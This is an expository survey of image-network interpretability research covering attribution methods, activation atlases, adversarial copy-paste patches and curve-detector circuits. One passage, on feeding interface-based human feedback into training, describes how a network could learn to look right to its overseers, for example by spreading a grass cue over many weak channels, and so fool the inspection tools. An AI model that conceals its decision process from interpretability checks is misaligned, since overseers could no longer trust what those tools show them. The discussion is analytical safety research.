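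A grammar of this kind generates combinations without establishing which are accurate. It is useful mainly as a checklist. For example, it makes it easy to see that a saliency map is attribution on the input layer with pixels as atoms, and that both the layer and the atoms could be different.

The group released Lucid, a library written mostly by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, on the same day as the essay. Users can change its three parts independently: the *objectives* determine what to maximize, the *parameterization* determines how to describe the image, and the *transforms* determine which random changes the image has to withstand. Lucent keeps the same division. For networks whose single neurons don't match meanings as well as InceptionV1's do, Lucid's developers suggested using groups of neurons in place of semantic dictionaries.

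### Feedback on how a model decides

If the grammar includes the network's weights as a substrate, people could use an interface to change the network as well as to look at it. Olah and his co-authors connect this with learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge what a model does and training pushes it towards what they prefer. The method suits goals that are hard to write as a formula, but people can only judge what they see. A model may discriminate too subtly for them to notice, or it may make decisions in a bad way that has no bad consequences in the cases that come up during training.

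"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggests that people could use an interface to judge a network's decision process as well as its output. For example, a network might recognize Labradors partly from the lawns they sit on. If it labels every training photograph correctly, people who see only the labels will have nothing to object to, but they could object if the interface showed them that a grass detector contributes more than a floppy-ear detector. Since nearly all of the essay's techniques are differentiable, training could in principle use this feedback to adjust the weights directly through them.

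The essay warns that this idea would optimize the model to look right in the interface, and that "this may lead to the model fooling us". In the Labrador case, training could remove the network's reliance on grass, or it could spread the same information over hundreds of channels, each too weak to appear among the top contributors. Either change would satisfy the judge. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues later showed that such a gap between picture and behaviour is possible by building misleading networks on purpose, but it remains unclear how readily ordinary training would produce one. Olah and his co-authors proposed the idea without trying it. They concluded that it would put interpretability methods in an adversarial setting, where the methods need to be more trustworthy than they do for inspection alone.

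### What the authors trusted

The Building Blocks of Interpretability raised two doubts about its own methods. One was whether a neuron means the same thing from one photograph to the next, as a semantic dictionary assumes. The team's checks in 2017 had convinced them that many neurons in InceptionV1 do, although they also found some that respond to a mixture of things. The paper suggested that an interface could show several images for such a neuron, or use other directions in place of neurons. It added that a detector can be useful without being flawless, and that its mistakes can be interesting in themselves.

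The other doubt concerned attribution, because when several inputs produce an output jointly, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a dog detector computes max(0, ear + fur − 1), and both inputs go from 0 to 1. If the ear input increases first, the output stays at 0 until the fur input raises it to 1, so the fur gets all the credit. In the reverse order, the ear gets all the credit. The essay calls such attribution *path-dependent*. Activation times gradient doesn't require choosing an order, but it credits each input with 1, for a total of 2 when the output is 1.

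Olah and his co-authors thought that attribution between adjacent layers was reliable because each layer is an essentially linear step from the one before. In the example, before the cut-off at zero, the ear adds 1 to the detector's sum, the fur adds 1 and a constant subtracts 1, regardless of order. The gradient for each input to such a sum is its weight, so activation times gradient gives that input's exact share. The circuits articles later examined the weights directly.

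The argument holds for neighbouring convolutions, but less well for neighbouring blocks of InceptionV1, which are what the essay means by layers. Many channels in a block come from two successive convolutions with a cut-off at zero between them, and a pooling step separates some of the blocks. For layers further apart, the authors relied on experience. They had found attributions between high-level features and the output much more consistent than attributions back to the pixels, so they believed that path-dependence didn't dominate. They gave no measurements.

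They also mention possible "technicalities about correlated inputs". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. The proof requires several models that do about equally well but rely on different correlated features. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from one network which features matter for recognizing dogs in general, but less of a problem for the essay, which is about how one particular network treated one photograph.

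### The critics of attribution

Three papers co-written by Been Kim address whether attribution methods can be trusted. None tests the essay's interfaces, but each is relevant to the formula behind them.

The essay cites *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), in which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues changed a network's input without affecting its output. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of a handwritten digit and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. For example, with a weight of 2, an input of 1 and no constant, the sum is 2, and input times gradient is also 2. After the shift, the input is 0 and the constant is 2, so the sum is still 2, but input times gradient is 0. The plain gradient stays the same. By choosing the shift carefully, the researchers could make the heat map for a digit show almost anything, including a hand-drawn cat.

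The trouble comes from using zero as the point of comparison. For pixels, the meaning of zero depends on how the image was stored. In a hidden layer, a channel with an activation of zero has detected nothing, so the objection is weaker for the essay's use. It still applies in part, because a channel that is equally active in every photograph gets credit for its full activation, although it does nothing to distinguish this photograph from the others. Comparing with the channel's average might be more informative.

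In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heat map changes when the network's learned weights change. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers, block by block, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients over positions and multiplies them by the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps for the randomized network as for the trained one.

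Input times gradient gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks had been randomized, but the signs stopped matching the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because multiplying a picture by random numbers still gives something that looks like the picture. The same will happen with activation times gradient in a hidden layer. A strong activation at the puppy's ear will tend to produce a large contribution there whatever the gradient is, so a highlighted ear is weak evidence. The sign and the comparison between classes are better evidence because they depend on the learned weights.

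For mixed5b, the essay's own method is close to Grad-CAM. After that block, the network only averages over positions and applies one set of weights per class, so the gradient is the same at every position. There is less evidence about how the method would do on these tests at earlier layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights. The essay's spatial maps modify the gradients at the pooling steps. This is probably harmless, because the adjustment keeps negative gradients, which Guided BackProp discards, but the essay doesn't report a test with random weights.

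Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a rich enough class of models, conclusions drawn from certain attribution methods about how a model behaves near a given input cannot be guaranteed to be better than a guess. The theorem covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its value at some baseline, and *linear*, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others, have both properties.

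A model with one input shows how Integrated Gradients can mislead a user. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, rises to 5, and then falls to 2 at the actual input. Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 2 − 0 = 2. The attribution is positive even though the output is falling at the input, so a user would be wrong to conclude that raising the input further would raise the output. With one input, the attribution depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path, so it would be the same whether the output was rising or falling at the actual input.

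Activation times gradient isn't complete in a network with constants, such as InceptionV1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It works well for small changes because activations are never negative, so the attribution has the same sign as the slope. But the essay uses attribution to support the claim that the floppy ear *caused* the network to say "Labrador retriever", which is a claim about what would happen without the ear. In the one-input model, activation times gradient is negative, which suggests that the input lowered the output, although removing it would lower the output by 2. Integrated Gradients is right about the effect of removing the input. Which method is better depends on the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues ask researchers to define the task first.

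They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the results of several attribution methods with the effect of slightly changing one input at a time. On tabular data, the plain gradient and other local methods could do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. The inputs there were single pixels, which Olah and his co-authors had already rejected as units, so the result is weak evidence about channels.

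Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model many times as a remedy, which would work well for the essay. One can set the floppy-ear channel to zero, or to its average, rerun the rest of the network and read off the two logits. This takes one run per channel, or a few hundred for a whole layer. It measures the channel's effect instead of estimating it from a slope, though the result can still mislead if another ear detector makes up for the missing one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports no such runs, not even for the channels in its opening figure, and this omission seems more serious than its choice of attribution method.

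### No test on users

Olah and his co-authors call their interfaces speculative. They write that a trustworthy interface should not mislead its users about the model, that theirs could be better in this respect, and that improving them would take research in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. They report no experiment with users, and no later study seems to have tested the combined interfaces. Such a study might have shown people how much the floppy ear contributed to the network's answer, then asked them to predict the answer with the ear covered.

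*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) built a related interface, in which people name the activations in the second-to-last layer that dominate a decision, and tested it in a small formative study. The Tübingen experiments tested optimized images, and Ramaswamy's studies tested the number of concepts. Their results don't transfer directly to an interface that combines these parts, because a person who sees a mediocre picture with a heat map and a score may do better than one who sees only the picture, or may simply become more confident.

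*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) still combines attribution at a hidden layer with visualization and NMF, and cites the essay as its model for showing both where a network sees something and what it sees there. For attribution it uses DeepLift, which compares activations with a reference, after also testing gradient times activation. It avoids the input layer because attribution to pixels tends to be either insensitive to the trained weights or noisy. Olah and his co-authors made the same choice in 2018, and the results of Adebayo and colleagues now support it.

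## Activation Atlas, 2019

Each grid of tiles in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* covers a single photograph, so a reader would have to look through thousands of grids and remember them to find out what else a layer can detect. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published on 6 March 2019, condenses each layer's responses to a million photographs into one map. *Feature Visualization* had left open which combinations of channels are worth looking at, and the atlas shows the ones that real photographs activate. Carter and colleagues compare single neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which give much less insight into English than common words do.

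### How the program draws the map

The program runs a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and keeps one activation vector from each. It picks the position at random but avoids the edges of the layer, where the border of the picture distorts the activations. In a layer of 14 by 14 positions, it keeps one vector out of 196, so a photograph of a dog on a lawn may contribute only a vector from the grass. This is probably one reason ground and water take up so much of the finished map.

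Each vector has several hundred entries, about 512 in the middle layers. The program places the vectors on a plane using UMAP, which is designed to keep vectors that are close in the original space close together on the plane. The axes of the plane have no meaning. The program then draws a grid over the points, averages the original vectors in each cell and optimizes an image for each average. It can also scale each image by the number of vectors in its cell.

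The averaging works only if UMAP puts similar vectors in the same cell. Suppose there are only two channels. If a cell contains (4, 0) and (4, 1), their average, (4, 0.5), resembles both. If it contains (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), a combination that neither photograph produced. The optimizer will still make an image for it.

Each tile also gets a class label. For every activation vector, the program estimates the contribution to each of the 1,000 logits with the activation-times-gradient formula from *Building Blocks*, then averages these estimates over the cell. The label is the class with the highest average. In mixed5b the logits depend linearly on the activations, so the gradient holds for large changes as well as small ones. In earlier layers the estimates are only approximate, and in the earliest ones the averages are so small that the top class is fairly arbitrary. In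 mixed4c, some tiles that show bare ground are labeled "doormat" or "ant". Such a label means only that activations of this kind tend to raise that logit, not that the network detected the object.

### An objective that emphasizes the angle

To make an image for a direction v, the usual method maximizes the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces at one position. The optimizer can raise this number by turning h towards v or simply by making h longer. Carter and colleagues found it helpful to give the angle more weight, by multiplying the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

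$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\,\cos^n(h, v)$$

If n = 2 and v = (1, 0), the vector h = (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with v and a length of 5, so the cosine is 0.6 and the score is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. The vector h = (3, 0) has the same dot product but points exactly along v, so it scores 3. The ordinary objective scores these two vectors equally and ranks (6, 8), with a dot product of 6, above both. The new objective gives (6, 8) only 2.16, less than (3, 0). Length still affects the new score, since doubling h doubles it.

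Avoiding the wrong channels matters more for an atlas than for a single channel, because each cell's average is a specific mixture of hundreds of channels. An image that strongly activates the right channels along with many wrong ones would misrepresent that mixture.

Carter and colleagues also report that whitening the activations can improve the images, though they don't fully understand why. One plausible reason is that some channels are active almost everywhere. For example, the activation vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) differ in their second and third channels, but the cosine between them is 0.99, so optimizing an image for either would give nearly the same result. Whitening shrinks the large shared part, so the differences have more effect on the image.

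### From mixed3b to mixed5b

In mixed4c, animal heads occupy the top left of the map. They are generic mammal parts, such as eyes, fur and noses, more than particular species. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and finally water. The network doesn't seem to separate lakes from oceans at this layer, since the labels "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" appear among "starfish" and "stingray". The other side of the map shows text, people, and round fruit sorted mostly by colour. The people all have similar skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

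Concepts become more specific in later layers. For "cabbage", the tiles in mixed3b are nondescript, those in mixed4c look like leaves of any plant, and those in mixed5b show leaves curled into a ball. Some concepts also merge. Sand and water occupy separate tiles in mixed4c, both of which strongly support "sandbar", but they share one tile in mixed5b.

Carter and colleagues found a similar pattern for the class "fireboat". They set each tile's opacity by how much it contributed to the "fireboat" logit, and in mixed4d three separate groups of tiles remained visible: windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network has to separate the two classes by their surroundings, water for the boat and buildings for the streetcar. This is a plausible account of how a middle layer could contribute to a decision, but it rests on averaged slopes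 and on examples that the essay describes as cherry-picked. Carter and colleagues didn't test it, for instance by removing the water from a fireboat photograph.

Activation Atlas also describes how the shape of the whole map changes from layer to layer. Mixed4a has a vague "mammalian" area. In mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and food between them, and by mixed4e the regions have become narrow "peninsulas". The tiles do look more specific in later layers. The shape of the map is weaker evidence, because it depends on UMAP as well as the network, and the essay doesn't measure the separation in the original activation space.

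### From comparing classes to pasting patches

To study one class, the program can drop every activation that doesn't support it and lay out the rest again. A strict filter keeps only activations that support the class more than any other, while a looser one keeps every activation that adds a large amount to the class's logit. An underwater patch with fish that adds 2 to the "snorkel" logit and 3 to the logit of some fish would pass only the looser filter. With the strict filter, the "snorkel" map shows ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. With the looser one, it also includes things that accompany snorkelling, such as fish.

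Carter and colleagues then made diagrams comparing pairs of similar classes. A tile's horizontal position is the difference between its contributions to the two classes' logits, so it is meaningful in a way that it isn't in the full atlas. Only the vertical position is set by t-SNE, an older layout method similar to UMAP.

In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", a tile on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it strongly supported the class "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. They pasted something resembling the tile into a photograph of a snorkeller to see how the scores changed. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a detector on the shark side seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink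 mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label became "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball".

A third comparison, "frying pan" against "wok", suggested noodles as a patch. Pasting them into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original score less than the other patches had, which fits the noodles' position nearer the middle of the diagram.

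For a broader test, "Activation Atlas" tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two in five photographs. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each patch raised this to about half. The lower figure is the better guide to a patch's usual effect, because choosing the best of several attempts tends to raise the success rate. The paper also compared each patch with a square of random noise, to check whether the patch worked only by hiding part of the photographed object.

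This result is among the strongest evidence in the series that the optimized images can reveal something true about a network. The visualization suggested a mistake that nobody had been looking for, and changing real photographs confirmed it. The cause is less certain. Adding a baseball to a photo of a whale makes the network label it a shark, but that doesn't prove that the network confuses stitching with teeth. A plain white ball would be a useful comparison. Carter and colleagues stress that not every pair of classes yields a patch that changes the label, that many tiles have no effect, and that they tested only one network. They don't report how many comparisons produced no such patch.

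### Automating the search

The essay had suggested that a different approach would probably suit a systematic search. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) replaced the atlas with the image-generator method that later did best in the tests with planted trojans. They used it to make patches that cause a ResNet-50 to mistake one class for another, and a person then looked for a natural object that resembled the patches. The patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, which suggested a traffic light. Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed the classifier's answer from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97%.

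Because the optimizer works on photographs of the source class, it can find features that matter only in such photographs. Casper and colleagues found no sign that a visualization method inspired by the atlas could suggest useful patches for making a network classify Indian elephants as African elephants, as the two classes share many features. They designed that baseline themselves, so the result is weaker evidence against the essay's own class comparisons, which also take both classes into account.

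Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, was also among those in the trojan tests. For each pair of classes it works as follows:

1. The generator produces ten artificial patches that push photographs of the first class towards the second.
2. The classifier processes these patches and 265,457 candidate images, nearly all natural, and the program records the activations just before the final scores.
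3. The program keeps the 300 natural images whose activations point in the most similar direction to those of an artificial patch. It leaves out any that the classifier already associates with the target class.
4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine ImageNet attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier work, including the three from the atlas essay. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, pairing each of the 1,000 classes with the five that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected, 3,451 (6.9%) changed the label in at least half of the photographs. Pieces cut from real photographs of the target class, screened the same way, reached that level in 10.4% of cases. Many of the mistakes are easy to describe. For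 example, adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope changes the label to "carton", and black and white birds push the label towards "killer whale".

SNAFUE did much worse on classes that have little in common. In 100 attempts to make a network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the artificial patches usually did. This may be a weakness of SNAFUE, or there may be few natural objects that can cause such a confusion. The three comparisons in the atlas essay had the advantage of being between similar classes. SNAFUE also leaves a person to decide what the ten chosen images have in common, though a captioning network was also tried for this.

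### What a flat map leaves out

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists many limitations of the method. An atlas shows only what the sampled photographs activate, so they must come from the relevant distribution, and there must be enough of them, though 100,000 activations often sufficed. Two atlases can't be compared directly, whether they show two layers or two slightly different networks, because similar features end up in unrelated places. This makes atlases a poor tool for seeing what a change to a network did. Making one takes several minutes to several hours.

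The atlas also loses more basic information about how channels combine. Twenty channels that could only be on or off would already allow more than a million combinations, and a layer has hundreds of channels with many possible values. To keep this manageable, the atlas shows only combinations that occur in photographs. A tile of sand and water doesn't show that sand and water might be separate parts that the network could combine with other things. Carter and colleagues thought matrix factorization might help but didn't know how.

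The result also depends on the settings. UMAP and t-SNE can give different maps, and a grid that is too coarse can average away an important feature. Carter and colleagues tried several methods that cluster the vectors in the original space, which would guarantee that each average lies close to real activations. They rejected these methods, partly because the images looked worse and were less interpretable. That is reasonable for a display that people have to read, but choosing a method for readability may make the layer look tidier than it is.

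How much a flat layout distorts has since become a subject of its own. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that a t-SNE picture with clear clusters can come from data with almost none. The method turns the distances d from a point i to the other points into probabilities of being its neighbour:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

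Here σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood around point i. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the fraction doesn't change. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, and the ratio of the distances falls from 3 to about 1.04, but the picture stays the same. The order of the neighbours also stays the same, so this does little harm to a method that only needs similar vectors to land in the same cell.

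Their result on outliers is more worrying for an atlas. t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others, and in practice it often puts distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. A rare response, which might be the most interesting in the layer, could then be lost in the average of a crowded cell. The full atlases use UMAP, which the proofs don't cover, but the maps of single classes mostly use t-SNE.

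The evidence on UMAP comes mainly from biology. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data with its 30 nearest on the plane. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, so the two lists typically shared fewer than 14 of their 30 entries. Groups of cells that were all close together and groups that were all far apart looked the same after the reduction. Chari and Pachter concluded that such plots are counter-productive even for exploration.

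Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that preserving distances is the wrong test. They agreed that UMAP and t-SNE recover fewer than 40% of a cell's true nearest neighbours. But cells could be classified correctly from their neighbours on the plane over 90% of the time, so those neighbours tend to come from nearby in the original data. They recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and then checking those hypotheses in the full data.

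The reply seems right about what an atlas needs most, since a tile can be a fair average even if its cell contains near neighbours instead of the very nearest. It gives less support to interpreting the space between the tiles. Carter and colleagues traced paths across their map, for example from one person to a crowd, or from water through beach to rocky cliffs, but warned that they didn't know how these paths run in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists false trajectories among the known artifacts of such layouts. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), researchers still commonly interpret the distances between clusters in layouts that don't preserve them.

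### Atlases since 2019

Some later work applies the same method to different data. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) makes an atlas for a single feature. It lays out photographs by how much each part of an earlier layer contributed to that feature, averages the contributions in each grid cell and makes an image for each average. It then passes these images back through the network and colours each image's border by the feature's actual activation, a check that the 2019 atlas lacks. The new atlas also shows moderate responses, which ordinary optimized images leave out. For example, channel 9 of mixed3b seems to be inhibited by coarse patterns, but the paper argues that the inhibition keeps its response to them moderate rather than making it strongly negative.

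*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an atlas on users. The researchers made atlases for a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue and asked four pathologists to label the tiles. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.75 for real images, 0.58 for atlas tiles and 0.31 for images optimized for a class logit. With four broad cancer groups, kappa for atlas tiles was 0.82. It was 0.59 when the pathologists also had to tell colon cancer from rectal cancer, and 0.11 with eleven cancer types.

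Atlas tiles may be easier to recognize than class images because the optimizer has to reproduce activations that real tissue caused, a constraint that is absent when it maximizes a logit. Gustav and colleagues enforced this constraint more strictly than the 2019 essay did, by minimizing the squared distance to the average activation. They chose the layer after inspecting all 24, so the result may make the method look somewhat better than it is. They also caution that agreement among pathologists shows that the tiles can be read consistently, not that the pathologists understand the model's decisions.

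Other researchers map learned directions instead of activations. The directions come from *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. A sparse autoencoder can learn tens of thousands of directions or more per layer, which makes a map appealing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP to map such directions for models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, but only for qualitative exploration.

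Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, studied 65,000 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one case, UMAP misrepresented the distance between two features about music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space. They therefore put a second view beside the UMAP map. It covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a dot and links two dots if their balls share a feature. They also show only features that match a chosen list of concepts, such as foods and animals, because a map of everything is too crowded to read. This filter relies on a written description of each feature, which another language model produced and which may be wrong.

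*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that UMAP produced shapeless clouds when used to map feature directions from two models of gene activity. UMAP tries to keep near neighbours together, but these directions had hardly any because they were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0.0007. The study instead linked features that were active together and drew the resulting network. The 2019 atlas uses the same kind of information, since each of its million vectors records which channels were active together in one patch of a photograph.

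## Zoom In and the circuits articles, 2020 to 2021

An activation atlas shows which combinations of channels occur in photographs, but not how a layer computes them from the previous layer. Carter and her co-authors had only averaged slopes as evidence when they proposed that InceptionV1 recognizes a fireboat from windows, cranes and water. The circuits articles examine the weights, set during training, that connect each layer to the next.

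Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, the year he moved from Google Brain to OpenAI. According to the contributor notes of *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh then worked out how several more neurons work, Ludwig Schubert analysed a family of neurons called high-low frequency detectors, and Nick Cammarata worked on larger circuits and the curve detectors. Shan Carter and Michael Petrov are also credited on the essay, and all six contributors were at OpenAI when it appeared in March 2020. Mordvintsev had stayed at Google, and Olah and colleagues write that they owe all their work on InceptionV1 to his early explorations.

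### Three speculative claims

In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, and the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues cite him to explain why they would rather state a strong claim that may be false than a safe one. They call their own claims speculative:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions in a layer.
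2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits."
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Zoom In also claims that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. Its claims are partly recommendations about what is worth studying, and experiments can't settle those.

Olah and colleagues claim only that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, is understandable, and they base this on thousands of hours spent studying neurons. They count a feature as meaningful if it responds to a property that can be put into words, even if the response is noisy or imperfect. This makes the claim hard to refute without a limit on how noisy the response can be. They acknowledge disagreement from many researchers, who think that image networks mainly detect texture or that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken.

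The circuits studied in Zoom In were often small, with fewer than a dozen features, and each had many weaker connections that the essay did not explain. Zoom In offered only anecdotal evidence for its third claim, that similar features and circuits form across different models. It suggested that circuits research could continue if this claim were false, but that researchers would have to start afresh with each important model.

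### Ten channels for curves

The main test case is a family of ten channels in mixed3b, each of which responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) chose this family because it lies between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears or faces. A program can easily draw curves, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that researchers can follow every connection back to the input.

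The claim that a channel detects curves can mean several things, and Cammarata and colleagues defend four of them. The curve itself causes the response, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The channel responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. It has no important second function. The family of curve-detecting channels covers every orientation.

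Cammarata and colleagues rely mostly on optimized images for the causal claim. These images always show curves, even when a diversity term pushes them to differ from one another. But they show only the extreme end of a unit's range, and Cammarata and colleagues say that nothing replaces looking at how the unit responds to photographs. They did the laborious part of this for only one channel, 379. Its activation before the cut-off at zero averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Above zero, activations become exponentially rarer as they get larger.

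Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into four groups: correctly angled curves, imperfect curves, patches without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The patches came in equal numbers from each activation range, so rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. He and his colleagues then plotted each group's share at every activation level and found that the groups separated cleanly. Strong activations come from curves and weak ones from flatter or interrupted curves, while the most negative sums come from curves at opposing angles.

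A plot like this can make a unit look more selective than it is, because it gives a one-in-a-million activation as much space as a common one. Weighting each activation level by how often it occurs makes the strong activations too rare to see, and shows that most of the patches labelled as curves fall where the channel responds weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues think this is at least partly due to labelling errors and the rarity of curves.

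They prefer to weight activations by their contribution to the expected value, which is an activation's size times its frequency. As an invented example, if an activation of 50 occurs in 4% of cases and one of 500 in 0.3%, the weak one adds 2 to the average and the strong one 1.5. The weak one counts only a third more, even though it is 13 times as common. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of channel 379's output.

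That is a modest figure for a unit that supposedly has only one function. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, with some evidence. For individual patches, they optimized an image for the mixed3a channels that had influenced channel 379. Many of these images show faint curves that Cammarata had missed, having looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The article suggests that the channel detects curves better than people do in such cases.

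It may, but the evidence is a little circular. The channel's main inputs are line and curve detectors, so an image made from what influenced the channel will tend to contain lines and curves anyway. Having a second person label the same patches without knowing the hypothesis would have been a better check.

Two other experiments don't depend on labels. When the researchers rotated photographs that strongly activate one channel, its response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the response of the channel for the next orientation rose. They also used a program to draw curves of varying orientation and radius. These simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. To test whether any shape at the preferred orientation would activate the channel, they drew two straight lines meeting at a corner and gradually rounded the corner into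 an arc. The response grew stronger as the shape became rounder.

The drawings also showed that the detectors are fragile. Changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see moved their activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues report the same fragility in other families.

The ten channels also leave gaps between their orientations, which the article attributes partly to *double curve* channels that respond to two angles each. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found further curve detectors among the learned directions, at angles the channels had missed. This supports the claim that the network represents curves at every angle, but it also shows a limit of studying a layer one channel at a time, since that method could not have found these detectors.

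### Reading a weight

A weight between two hidden layers cannot be interpreted without knowing what the units at both ends respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compare this to reverse engineering a compiled program, which requires first naming the values in memory. For a network, an image optimized to activate a unit serves as that unit's name. The semantic dictionaries in *Building Blocks* had already used such images to label activations.

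The weights between two convolutional layers form an array indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing both channels leaves a small grid, 5 by 5 for the curve detectors, which one can draw in colour between pictures of the input and output channels. Voss and colleagues call this *contextualizing* the weights.

The grids connecting early curve detectors in mixed3a to the full ones in mixed3b turned out to be readable. Positive weights lie along the shape of the curve when the two detectors have similar orientations, and the weights there are negative when the orientations are opposed.

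A made-up arch detector illustrates the computation. At each of three positions along the arch, it gives a weight of 0.5 to an early arch detector and −0.5 to an early detector of upside-down arches. It then adds a constant of −10.

| Drawing | Early arch detector | Early upside-down detector | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 at each position | 0 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 5 |
| Straight line | 4 at each position | 0 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 0 |
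| Upside-down arch | 0 | 10 at each position | −15 − 10 = −25 | 0 |

Someone who knows what the early detectors do can work out the last column without running the network. The upside-down arch also gets the most negative sum, as opposing curves did for channel 379.

The grids rotate with the detectors, a pattern that Olah and colleagues call *equivariance*. Ten early and ten late detectors would give 100 grids to inspect, but if only the angle between the two detectors matters, ten grids contain all the information.

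All this depends on the 2018 argument that attribution between adjacent layers can be exact, because each input adds its activation times its weight to a unit's sum before the cut-off. *Curve Detectors* uses the absolute value of this product for the images that revealed the faint curves. Attribution applies to a single image because it includes the activation. The weight alone is the same for every image, so a claim about weights describes what the unit does with any input.

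The curve detectors don't meet the condition exactly. *Curve Detectors* calls the sum a linear function of mixed3a, but *Zoom In* mentions a *bottleneck* in between, a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels and has its own cut-off at zero. The published grids show the weights of the bottleneck and the 5 by 5 convolution multiplied together, without this cut-off.

Suppose a bottleneck channel computes max(0, 2p − 3q) and feeds the curve detector with a weight of 1. The combined weights are 2 for p and −3 for q, so for p = 1 and q = 2 they give a contribution of −4, while the true contribution is 0. The error needn't be large in practice, but a drawing of the combined weights is an approximation too.

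### A curve detector written by hand

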